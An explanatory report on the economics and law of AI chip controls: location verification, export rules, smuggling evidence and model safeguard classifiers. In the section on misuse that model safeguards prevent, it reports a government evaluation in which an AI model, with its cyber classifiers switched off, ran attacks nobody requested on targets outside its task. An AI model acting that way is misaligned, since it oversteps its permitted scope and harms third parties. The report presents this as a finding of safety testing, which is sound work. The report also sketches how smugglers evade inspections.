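# The side effects of controls built into AI chips, data centres and model access

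## What do these controls do, and what counts as an externality?

Controls on the supply of artificial intelligence (AI) limit who may buy AI chips, who may rent them in a data centre, and what a model will do for which user. Many are ordinary laws, which officials enforce with licences, inspections and fines. A growing number are embedded controls, which are rules that the technology enforces or checks through the chip, its firmware (the low-level software that runs it), the cloud platform or the model service. Both kinds can help or hurt people who didn't choose them, such as a researcher whose question a model refuses or a hospital whose rented server stops working. Economists call these effects externalities.

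### Why governments can control AI chips

Computing power is easier to control than the other ingredients of AI. Data and algorithms can be copied at almost no cost, while chips have to be made, shipped, housed and powered. The American company Nvidia designs most of the processors used to train large models, called graphics processing units (GPUs). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML supplies. A government that can influence these few companies can therefore influence world supply. The chips are also concentrated in few places. Each sells for tens of thousands of dollars, and training a leading model takes many thousands of them at once, in buildings with their own cooling plant and grid connections.

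This control has gaps. Legally sold chips can be passed on to a buyer or country that isn't allowed to have them, which is called diversion, and customers on another continent can use chips remotely over the network. Location checks address diversion, and customer checks address remote use.

### Controls inside the chip

Most chip controls rely on attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity or state with a key stored inside it. The maker writes a secret key into the chip during manufacture and keeps a record of the matching public key. To check the chip, a server sends it a fresh random number. The chip combines the number with a fingerprint of its current firmware, signs the result with the secret key and sends it back. The server then checks the signature against the public key. A valid signature shows that the response came from that chip in that state, and the random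 number rules out a recording of an earlier response. The exchange does not show where the chip is or who is using it. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have supported attestation since the H100 generation of 2022, originally so that customers could check a rented machine before trusting it with confidential data.

Ping-based location verification adds a stopwatch to attestation. A server at a known place (a "landmark") sends the random number and times the signed reply. Signals in glass fibre cover about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose the reply arrives after 10 ms. The signal had to travel out and back, so the one-way trip took at most 5 ms, and

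distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km.

The chip is somewhere within about 1,000 km of the server. It is usually much closer, because cables bend, routers queue traffic and the chip needs time to compute its signature. If it were certain that signing alone took 2 ms, the limit would fall to 800 km.

Network delay can make a chip look farther away in a single ping than it is, but not closer. A congested line can therefore produce a false positive (a legitimate use wrongly stopped or flagged) by making a legitimately located chip look too far away. A GPU sold to Singapore and then moved to Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, needs at least 26 ms to reply to a Singapore server over fibre, so a reply within 5 ms rules out the move. To produce a false negative (a forbidden use wrongly let through), the smuggler would need a copy of the chip's key in a device near the server. A missing reply is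 harder to interpret than a slow one, because the chip may be in China, or it may be broken, unplugged or behind a firewall.

Resolution is also limited. A 1 ms round trip places the chip within a circle with a 100 km radius, which around Singapore includes parts of Malaysia and Indonesia. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie where all their circles overlap. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the best accuracy is about 20 miles. That distance corresponds to about a third of a millisecond of round-trip time. This accuracy is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Guangzhou, but not a data centre from a warehouse across town.

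Two further controls would act on the chip as well as observe it. A run licence is a time-limited permission that a chip needs to keep working at full power. The issuer signs a message naming one chip and an expiry, such as ninety days or a fixed number of calculations. The chip verifies the signature, counts down, and slows or halts unless a new licence arrives. Remote disablement, which critics call a kill switch, means switching off or slowing a chip from a distance. A smuggler can defeat it by keeping the machine off the internet, because the command has to reach the chip. A run licence expires even if the chip is offline, so it can also slow or halt a lawful laboratory's chips if a renewal fails to arrive.

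Attestation and timed location checks already run on commercial hardware. Remote disablement and run licences for exported AI chips remain proposals. Nvidia has opposed them on security grounds and stated that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

### Controls on customers and on models

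A cloud provider keeps the hardware it rents out, so it can turn a customer away or cut one off. Know-your-customer checks require the provider to establish who a customer is before giving access. The provider collects registration papers and payment details, asks about the intended use, traces ownership up to the ultimate parent company, and compares the names with government lists. Like the similar checks banks use against money laundering, these can be evaded by renting through a shell company or reseller.

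Further along the supply chain, controls apply to what the model does. A safeguard classifier is a program that scans requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, such as ones about weapons or computer intrusion. Typically it gives each text a score, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Lowering that threshold blocks more forbidden uses but also more legitimate ones. A better classifier reduces this trade-off but can't remove it, because a virologist and a would-be poisoner can type the same sentence. The usual remedy is trusted access, which gives vetted users model capabilities that are blocked for others, so the decision depends on who is asking as well as what they ask. OpenAI and Anthropic use both controls on their commercial services, as company policy.

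### The rules in December 2026

The customer check is the control on chips and data centres that American law already relies on. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export control agency, extended it to foreign data centres with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). This is an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency still takes comments. It took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

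Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will supply a large volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) puts the threshold at 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a score of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to roughly 760 of them. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) credits TechCrunch with a similar figure, 750. Leading models train on clusters many times that size, so the rule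 also covers computing well below the frontier, but a small firm that rents a few dozen chips falls outside it.

Several provisions make the threshold harder to evade. Linked data centres that share workloads count as one, and access through an intermediary also counts. If a data centre with chips already in place starts to supply a covered company above the threshold, its owner or operator must get permission. Data centres that were already doing so before the rule was published have 90 days to obtain a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows its users.

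The duty to check customers follows from the word "knows". An exporter that wants to claim ignorance must hold records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including their indirect ownership. If the data centre withholds these records, the National Law Review describes the refusal as a warning sign that the exporter must resolve before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further and advises clients that the law then presumes knowledge of a prohibited use. On either reading, a data centre in Norway with no Chinese customers has to collect ownership papers from its tenants to prove that it has none.

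The rule separately requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a raised risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives certain reports. Katten says the recipient must file these monthly, while Morrison Foerster says the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must file them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates to the five countries, probably because the rule also restores older licence requirements for whole groups of countries, which Morrison Foerster mentions but the list of five leaves out.

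BIS's power to do all this is open to argument. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency used to advise that renting out computing capacity fell outside the export regulations because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also lobbied for a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would expressly grant the authority, and The Standard still listed that bill as pending around the start of December. A company that challenged the rule in court could cite both facts. According to BIS's press statement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council drafted the rule ("super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI).

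As of the latest reports, the law does not require location checks, but the Chip Security Act would require them or something similar. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve attaching the Act to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited by the journalist Maggie Eastland. Negotiators had not then released the defence bill's final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so enactment is likely.

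Eastland's sources described the late changes as minimal, so earlier wording is a fair guide to the contents. Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026) offered a full version in June, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. It would have the Commerce Department study the available mechanisms and report within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days, and within a year require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. On-site audits, inventories and ping-based location verification would all qualify. So would periodic confirmation that all the chips are accounted for, given by a company headquartered in the United States or another that the department considers reliable. The bill calls this confirmation an attestation, but here the term means a company's statement rather than a signature produced by a chip. The department could also accept any other method that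 shows "with significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

The June wording of the bill is looser than The Standard's summary of it as a duty on chipmakers to track their processors. If the department agreed, a firm could comply by sending someone to check the chips against an inventory list. The department could set different methods for different regions and parties. It could demand a report if a mechanism still failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs, and it could keep a register of the location and current user of every exported chip. The requirement would not cover chips inside the United States or products that are not for data centres.

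Under Huizenga's text, nothing "may be construed to direct the Secretary" of Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a chip refuse to work outside a permitted area). This clause means the Act can't be treated as an order to mandate kill switches, but it doesn't prohibit them, and a neighbouring clause preserves the department's other enforcement powers under export law. An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), has much the same exclusion. That draft, a marked-up text, also contains wording about verifying what chips compute and altering the function of smuggled chips, which the June 2026 version lacks. The later version also relaxes one safeguard. The draft excluded any duty to adopt mechanisms that "undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, while the later version excludes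 only those that "meaningfully undermine" it.

Nvidia has made location checks a condition of doing business for some customers. On 30 November, shortly before its chief executive was due to testify in Congress on how its chips had reached China, the company announced that "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States must use its Fleet Intelligence software. The announcement, quoted in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*, says the software lets them "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". It combines data from the servers with the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*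 reports that Nvidia introduced the software in 2025, says it covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and will also inspect customers' sites after delivery.

Nvidia gave no start date for the scheme, Voltgrid News noted, and it has disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Eastland wrote that an industry group to which Nvidia belongs had earlier called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. A working tool on 100,000 chips weakens the claim of infeasibility, at least for customers who cooperate, but it is poor evidence that tracking would work on a customer who intends to divert chips and can take the machines offline first.

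### Externalities, compliance costs and transfers

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook case is factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Suppose a neocloud in Kuala Lumpur has to install Fleet Intelligence and document its customers. The hours its engineers and lawyers spend on this are a compliance cost, meaning what a regulated party itself spends to obey a rule. If a congested line then makes a location check fail, and the company takes servers offline while it investigates, a hospital that rents those servers loses a day's work. That loss is an externality, and so is the part of the compliance cost that the neocloud passes on to its customers in higher rents.

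Benefits can also be external or private. If the check keeps chips out of a foreign weapons programme, it makes people who paid nothing for it safer, which is an external benefit. Huizenga's amendment lists better stock-keeping among the possible gains from chip security mechanisms, but this is a private benefit because it goes to the company that owns the stock.

Some cases are hard to classify under this definition. A neocloud signs its contract with Nvidia voluntarily, so in one sense it took part in the decision, but it had no say over the terms and few other places to buy comparable chips. Calling its burden a compliance cost does not settle whether the burden is fair.

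Some losses are transfers, in which one party gains what another loses. The November rule can cause transfers because a local data centre company in Malaysia now needs a licence for advanced chips, while an American-owned competitor there can avoid one. Suppose that a contract worth $5 million in profit moves from the local company to the American one, and that the move delays the customer by three months, at a cost of $1 million. The world is then $1 million worse off, but Malaysia is at least $5 million worse off. An estimate that adds the $5 million to the rule's global cost and omits the American company's gain makes the rule look six times as costly as it is. Higher rents are also transfers, because the tenant's extra payment is the landlord's extra income. Economists call such effects pecuniary externalities, and many leave them out of the total except where the higher price pays for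 real work or drives customers away.

### The choice of baseline

The cost of a control depends on what it is compared with, and disputes about these controls often arise because people use different baselines without saying so. For example, a shipment of chips to Malaysia might be worth $100 million to the buyer and its users beyond what they pay for it. If tracking, with its audits and false alarms, uses up $3 million of that, the tracked sale is $3 million worse than free trade but $97 million better than a ban.

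The right comparison is with what the government would have done without tracking, which is often unknown. Suppose BIS would refuse a licence for the untracked shipment with probability *p*, but would always grant one for the tracked shipment. The expected value is 100 × (1 − *p*) million dollars without tracking and 97 million with it. The gain from tracking is therefore (100*p* − 3) million dollars, which is positive when *p* exceeds 3 per cent. Tracking may well be a net cost for a buyer in Britain, where refusal is unlikely. The November rule has raised *p* for buyers in Malaysia, so the same software may now be worth more than it costs them.

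The legal baseline can also differ from the practical one. The November rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set worldwide licence requirements that, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the government never enforced. The repeal removed a legal requirement for buyers in most of the world, but they had not needed a licence in practice, so a study that counted the repeal as a benefit would be counting a freedom they already had.

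Supporters of the Chip Security Act tend to compare its controls with a ban, arguing that chips whose location can be verified could go to countries that would otherwise get few or none. Huizenga's text gives this comparison some support because it calls for the Commerce Department to recommend looser export rules for countries whose chips have the mechanisms, but it calls only for recommendations. If the department tightened its demands and never loosened the licences, free trade or the existing licence system would be the fairer comparison, and most of the $97 million would disappear. The choice of comparison also affects the public's benefit, because a tracked sale probably allows more chips to be diverted than a well-enforced ban would, but fewer than an untracked sale.

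## What does the public gain from the controls?

Supporters of the controls claim four benefits for the public. Fewer chips would reach buyers barred by law. More chips could go legally to countries that now struggle to get them. Governments could sign agreements on AI that each side can check. And fewer people could use a model to make a weapon or break into computers. Most of the evidence concerns the first claim, and it is mainly about how many chips reach barred buyers, not how many a control would stop.

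### How many chips reach barred buyers

All estimates of chip smuggling rely on indirect evidence. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. A Financial Times investigation, cited in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips reached China over three months, after a brief stop in South-East Asian ports. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor usually imports the chips legally into a third country such as Malaysia, someone relabels them and ships them on, and the shell company disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

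Trade statistics provide another estimate. In September 2026 the non-profit research group Epoch AI found them consistent with more than $3 billion of advanced chips passing illegally through Malaysia to China between April 2024 and June 2025, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models*. At $30,000 to $70,000 a chip, that would be roughly 43,000 to 100,000 chips. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because misclassified goods and re-exports can also cause mismatches in trade figures. But the estimate covers only the route through Malaysia, so the total could be higher.

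*Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* (Fernholz) cites a much larger Epoch estimate, that about two million advanced chips entered China covertly in 2024 and 2025. This is hard to reconcile with the other numbers. Two million chips at $30,000 each would cost $60 billion, twenty times the Malaysian figure. The article also cites an Epoch estimate that Malaysia, the best-known route, imported 275,000 Nvidia accelerators in those two years. Either most of the two million travelled by other routes, or the count includes many cheaper chips.

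Criminal cases give a minimum estimate of how much smuggling takes place. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that the owner of a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a scheme that exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, or about 5,000 chips at $30,000 each. Singapore has charged three men with fraud, reportedly over chips bound for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Since 2024 the Commerce Department has been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought from Nvidia, and the Justice Department is now involved too, according to IBTimes UK's *'You Want Us To Believe You're This Naive?'*. A rise in cases can mean more smuggling or better policing, so the number of prosecutions is a poor guide to whether smuggling is growing.

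### Fingerprints in published models

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, published Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. He examined the publicly downloadable weights of Chinese models, the billions of numbers that determine a model's output. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April carried patterns matching Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that the United States bars from export to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched the older Hopper generation.

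The method relies on how software fills a model's weights at the start of training, using random-looking numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A GPU splits this job among many parallel workers, and the number of workers depends on how many processing units the chip has. *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (Kasanmascheff) gives DePue's simplified example. If 48 workers share the job, one of them fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but if 40 share it, the same three numbers land at positions 1, 41 and 81. Hopper chips have 132 processing units and Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Each unit runs 2,048 workers, so a Hopper H100 uses about 270,000 workers and a Blackwell B300 about 303,000.

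Training overwrites most of a model's starting numbers but leaves some intact, such as those for symbols that never appeared in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for ones that would reproduce the surviving numbers, then ran the recovered settings on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash exactly, while an H100 reproduced none. The result was reversed for the older DeepSeek-V3. The matches are very unlikely to be coincidental, because DePue's statistical model predicted that the best accidental match would score about 8 standard deviations above random variation, and the weakest of the six models scored 49. The method also correctly identified the hardware used for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*.

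A specially configured AMD chip could produce the same layout. DePue's group ruled this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and considers it very unlikely for the other five. The United States also restricts exports of that chip to China. A larger gap in the evidence is that a developer could create the starting numbers on one machine and train on another. The group also wrote that the findings "do not establish where the chips were located" or whether anyone broke the law, according to The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*.

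The location of the chips determines which control failed. A senior American official said in February that DeepSeek's Blackwell chips were probably in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. That would be smuggling, which location checks address. But the White House adviser Michael Kratsios has said that Moonshot also used Blackwell systems in Thailand. Renting chips abroad appeared to be legal when DePue published, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained*. A location check on a chip rented in Thailand would have found it where it was supposed to be. Only a customer check, like the one BIS imposed a few days later, could have caught that use.

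Few outsiders have tested the analysis. DePue says that senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic checked it, but he does not name them. According to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*, a Vietnamese news report, the public code came with data for only five sets of weights, which did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro, and no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips. This lack of replication does not refute the analysis, and the exact matches on real hardware would be hard to explain another way. However, the method may soon stop working, because a developer that knows about it can overwrite the surviving numbers before release or keep the weights private.

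Controls that stop most chip smuggling might not stop labs from training leading models. The group estimates that the five largest training runs used about 12,000 Blackwell chips in total, including 4,500 for Kimi K3, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) on the Russian technology site iXBT. The group has little confidence in these numbers, which depend on guesses about training time and efficiency. If they are right, and 140,000 chips are smuggled each year (the median estimate for 2024), a control that stopped 90 per cent of the smuggling would still let through 14,000 chips a year, enough for all five runs. The labs would, however, have fewer chips for experiments and for serving users.

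### What Nvidia denied and what it now concedes

Until recently Nvidia said it knew of no diversion of its AI chips. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* collects statements by Huang, the company's chief executive. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". That November he said the company had repeatedly sampled data centres around the world and found none. As late as October 2026 he said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs.

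A clean inspection does not guarantee that chips will stay where they were inspected. Unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) describe smugglers installing chips in data centres in permitted countries, waiting for inspectors to approve them, and then dismantling them and shipping them to China. Even an honest inspector would have found every chip in place. Repeated location checks would work better in such cases because they would continue after the inspectors had left.

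Huang retreated from his denials in stages. In a closed session with House committee leaders on 1 December 2026, he acknowledged that some American AI chips had reached China illegally but did not say they were Nvidia's, according to the Democratic congressman Gregory Meeks (quoted in WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (The Standard, *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*). He told one senator that he had first suspected diversion "around 2025", the year he denied it most firmly.

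Huang did not concede that Nvidia was at fault. According to Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling*, he attributed the leak to "our customer's customer's customer" and still maintained that Megaspeed had diverted nothing. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) wrote that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to anyone it believed would divert them, and that "no company alone can stop smuggling". The testimony settles whether smuggling happens, but not its scale.

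### Whether less smuggling would help

Even a control that works might not benefit the public much. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) argued that hardware-centred export controls are futile because Chinese companies such as Tencent both use restricted chips and find ways around the restrictions.

The strongest evidence against that view is how much Chinese developers still seem to need foreign chips. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* (2026) gives as its best guess that Chinese labs often run finished models on domestic chips but rarely use them to pre-train large ones, the initial stage of training on huge amounts of data. If so, losing foreign chips would hurt. But the dependence may not last. Huawei has brought its next AI chip forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and DeepSeek will reportedly train its next major model on Huawei hardware.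 Huang and David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued against the controls, saying that American sales discourage Huawei from catching up. A control could therefore reduce smuggling next year but strengthen a rival supplier five years later.

The answer also depends on which people are counted as the public. Slower AI development in China benefits an American who fears its military use, but it is a loss to a patient in Chengdu whose hospital would have used a model that was delayed.

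### Wider legal sales

Tracking widens legal sales only if officials then approve shipments they would otherwise have refused. So far BIS has offered a similar exchange only to American-owned companies, through the reporting exemption in its November rule. Other companies have faced tracking and tighter licensing at the same time, and the Chip Security Act provides only for recommendations on looser rules.

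Wider sales can also work against the first benefit. Suppose officials license 50,000 chips for a region without tracking, and 10 per cent are diverted. Tracking then cuts that share to 4 per cent, and officials respond by licensing 150,000. The number of diverted chips rises from 5,000 to 6,000, even though the control works as intended. Supporters who promise both more trade and less smuggling therefore need the diverted share to fall by a larger factor than sales grow. A government might still reasonably accept the extra smuggling, because buyers in the region would gain nearly 100,000 chips.

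### Agreements that states can check

Two rival governments might both prefer to limit the training of very powerful models, yet each might refuse because the other could cheat in secret. Arms control treaties eased a similar problem by letting inspectors count missiles. Inspectors can't count training runs in the same way, but each run needs thousands of chips, and those chips can keep records that inspectors could check.

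Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out one way to do this. Each chip would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would pick chips at random and check that their fingerprints fitted the record. Inspectors wouldn't need to see every chip. If a secret run used a fraction *f* of the chips on the register, a random sample of *n* would include at least one of them with probability

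1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

A run that used 1 per cent of the chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 300. A government that expected those odds would have much less reason to cheat, and its rival would have less reason to fear that it was cheating.

The calculation covers only chips on the register. A state with 12,000 smuggled chips in an unlisted building could train models on them without the sampling detecting it, so the agreement would depend on a nearly complete count of who holds the chips. This is the best argument for starting to track chips before any treaty exists, because years of unrecorded sales would be hard to reconstruct later.

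The present controls are still some way from this, because one country imposes them on its exports, whereas an agreement would have to bind both sides. China would have to open its Huawei chips to inspection, and the United States would have to accept checks on chips at home, which the Chip Security Act does not include. Unilateral tracking could make an agreement harder to reach. Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's processors after the bill appeared, and a state that believes the United States can spy on it through a chip is unlikely to trust the chip's reports.

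### Misuse that model safeguards prevent

The harm prevented by limiting what models will do depends on how many people attempt something terrible, how much a model raises their chance of success, and how many of the people a safeguard blocks cannot get the help elsewhere. Only the second factor has had much direct testing.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. The main measure was completion of the core sequence of tasks, which about 5 per cent of the AI group (roughly four people) and 7 per cent of the internet-only group (roughly five) achieved. The difference was not statistically significant.

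That result is evidence against the idea that a chatbot could turn anyone into a bioweapons maker in 2025, but it doesn't show that the models gave no help. So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest effect on completion. When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI lowered the rate) to 2.62 (AI more than doubled it). Developers have also released much stronger models since then.

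Findings from 2026 on computer attacks point the other way. The UK's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with the company's cyber classifiers switched off. The Next Web (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* that the model completed an attack nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 per cent. The two fields probably differ because a novice biologist still has to keep cells alive by hand, while a model can carry out a computer attack from start to finish.

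Neither experiment measured how much harm a safeguard prevents. The biology trial compared people with and without AI, and the cyber test ran without the classifiers. A developer can count the requests it blocks, but most may come from students, security professionals and curious people, and a determined attacker may switch to another model. Kimi K3 and the other models that DePue examined are available to download, so a user can run them without the original developer's filters. A safeguard on a commercial service therefore prevents only the harm that its model makes possible and the best downloadable model does not. That difference could be large just after a leading company releases a new model and shrink as open models improve.

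### A break-even sum

A simple sum shows how much a control has to achieve. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a control costs society $1 billion a year, including losses to bystanders, and that it makes a disaster costing $1 trillion less likely. It breaks even when

reduction in yearly probability = $1 billion ÷ $1 trillion = 0.001,

which is 0.1 percentage points. A control that cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent would just pay for itself. If the disaster would cost $100 billion, the control would need to cut the risk by a full percentage point. If it would cost $10 trillion, a hundredth of a point would be enough.

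Whether a control can deliver the required reduction of 0.1 percentage points depends on the risk at the start. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the control has to prevent one disaster in ten. With a yearly risk of 0.05 per cent, even a perfect control would fail the test, because the whole risk is smaller than the required reduction. A control is also less likely to pass if another control already reduces the same risk. If a classifier has already halved a 1 per cent risk, a chip control that would have prevented a tenth of all disasters now removes only 0.05 percentage points and fails the test.

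Nobody knows the true numbers yet, and waiting for experience won't help much. Suppose the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent without a control and 0.1 per cent with it, which is just enough improvement to break even. The chance of fifty years without a disaster is then about 90 per cent without the control and 95 per cent with it, so fifty years without a disaster would barely help distinguish a worthwhile control from one that does nothing. The risk would not stay constant for that long anyway, since models improve and attackers change their methods. Intelligence agencies may know of plots that failed, but the public can't check their accounts.

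The size of a possible disaster isn't enough to justify a control, because the same reasoning would justify almost any measure against a trillion-dollar harm, including several that duplicate each other. Supporters need to state the starting risk and the share of it that the control removes, so that others can dispute both figures. Opponents can't treat the absence of a disaster as proof that a control is useless, and a control that is sometimes evaded may still be worth having. Against a trillion-dollar harm, a control that costs $10 million a year breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, compared with a tenth of a point for one that costs $1 billion.

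## What do chip controls cost makers, buyers and allies?

Published figures for the cost of chip controls are low, largely because they leave out most of what companies will spend.

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's non-partisan budget agency, examined the version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved in March (*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act*, 2026). CBO assumed that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time staff to write regulations, process licence applications, look for unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. At an average of $240,000 each, they would cost $2.4 million a year, or $12 million over 2026–2031.

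CBO also has to flag any bill whose duties on private companies would cost more than a set amount in a year, which was $214 million in 2026. It judged that the Act's duties would stay below that threshold. Advanced chips already need an export licence, and no exporter is entitled to one, so CBO doesn't count a new licence condition as a mandate. Its estimate therefore excludes the location checks, the audits and the staff who run them, and the industry could spend more than $214 million on tracking. CBO counted only a much narrower duty on companies that need no licence but help to make, sell or transfer the chips. They would have to give the government information on request, which CBO expects them to have readily available.

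CBO's $12 million estimate covers what taxpayers would pay to supervise the control. It excludes what Nvidia and its customers would spend on tracking as a licence condition, so it would stay the same even if they spent $500 million a year.

### The price of a location check

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, has estimated the cost of the checks themselves. According to Transformer, it put the need at 100 to 500 new landmark servers, at about $25,000 a year each:

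100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year.

This cost comes to $25 to $125 per chip per year, or less than 0.5 per cent of the price of a $30,000 chip, when spread over the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia's software already covers. The cost per chip would fall as more chips were covered, because a server can time many more chips at little extra expense.

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives a still lower estimate of probably less than $1 million to set up a software-only system and maintain it for several years. Over four years, that is at most $250,000 a year, enough for only ten servers at the price above. The two estimates probably differ in whether the operator pays for new landmarks or borrows existing ones. A demonstration on H100 chips used ordinary Google cloud servers, so borrowing is possible, but a system with few landmarks would locate many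 chips less precisely.

Neither server bill includes the cost of following up alarms. Suppose 1 per cent of 100,000 chips fail to answer in a month, and those 1,000 chips are in 20 data centres. If someone visits every site at $20,000 a trip, the visits cost $400,000 a month, or $4.8 million a year, as much as running 192 landmark servers. These numbers are invented, but the real total would depend heavily on how often chips in legitimate use fail to answer and how many of those failures an operator can resolve by telephone. Each visit would also take up data centre staff time.

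Researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare what ping-based checks and physical inspections would cost and how many diverted chips each would be expected to detect. Inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of the researchers, Jacob Feldgoise.

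The main reason is probably that the cost of inspections grows faster with the number of data centres than the cost of landmark servers does. In an invented example, inspecting 200 data centres twice a year at $20,000 a visit would cost $8 million, and inspecting 400 would cost $16 million. A network of 200 landmark servers would cost $5 million in both cases and could check every connected chip daily. Inspections would cost less only below 125 sites, and even then an inspector would see each site on just two days a year.

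CSET's analysis ranks the methods but doesn't show whether either is worth its cost. Its scenarios all rest on the same modellers' assumptions about what inspections cost and how smugglers behave, so the number of scenarios adds less support than it seems to. Feldgoise himself said that ping-based checks have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling the added cost would deter.

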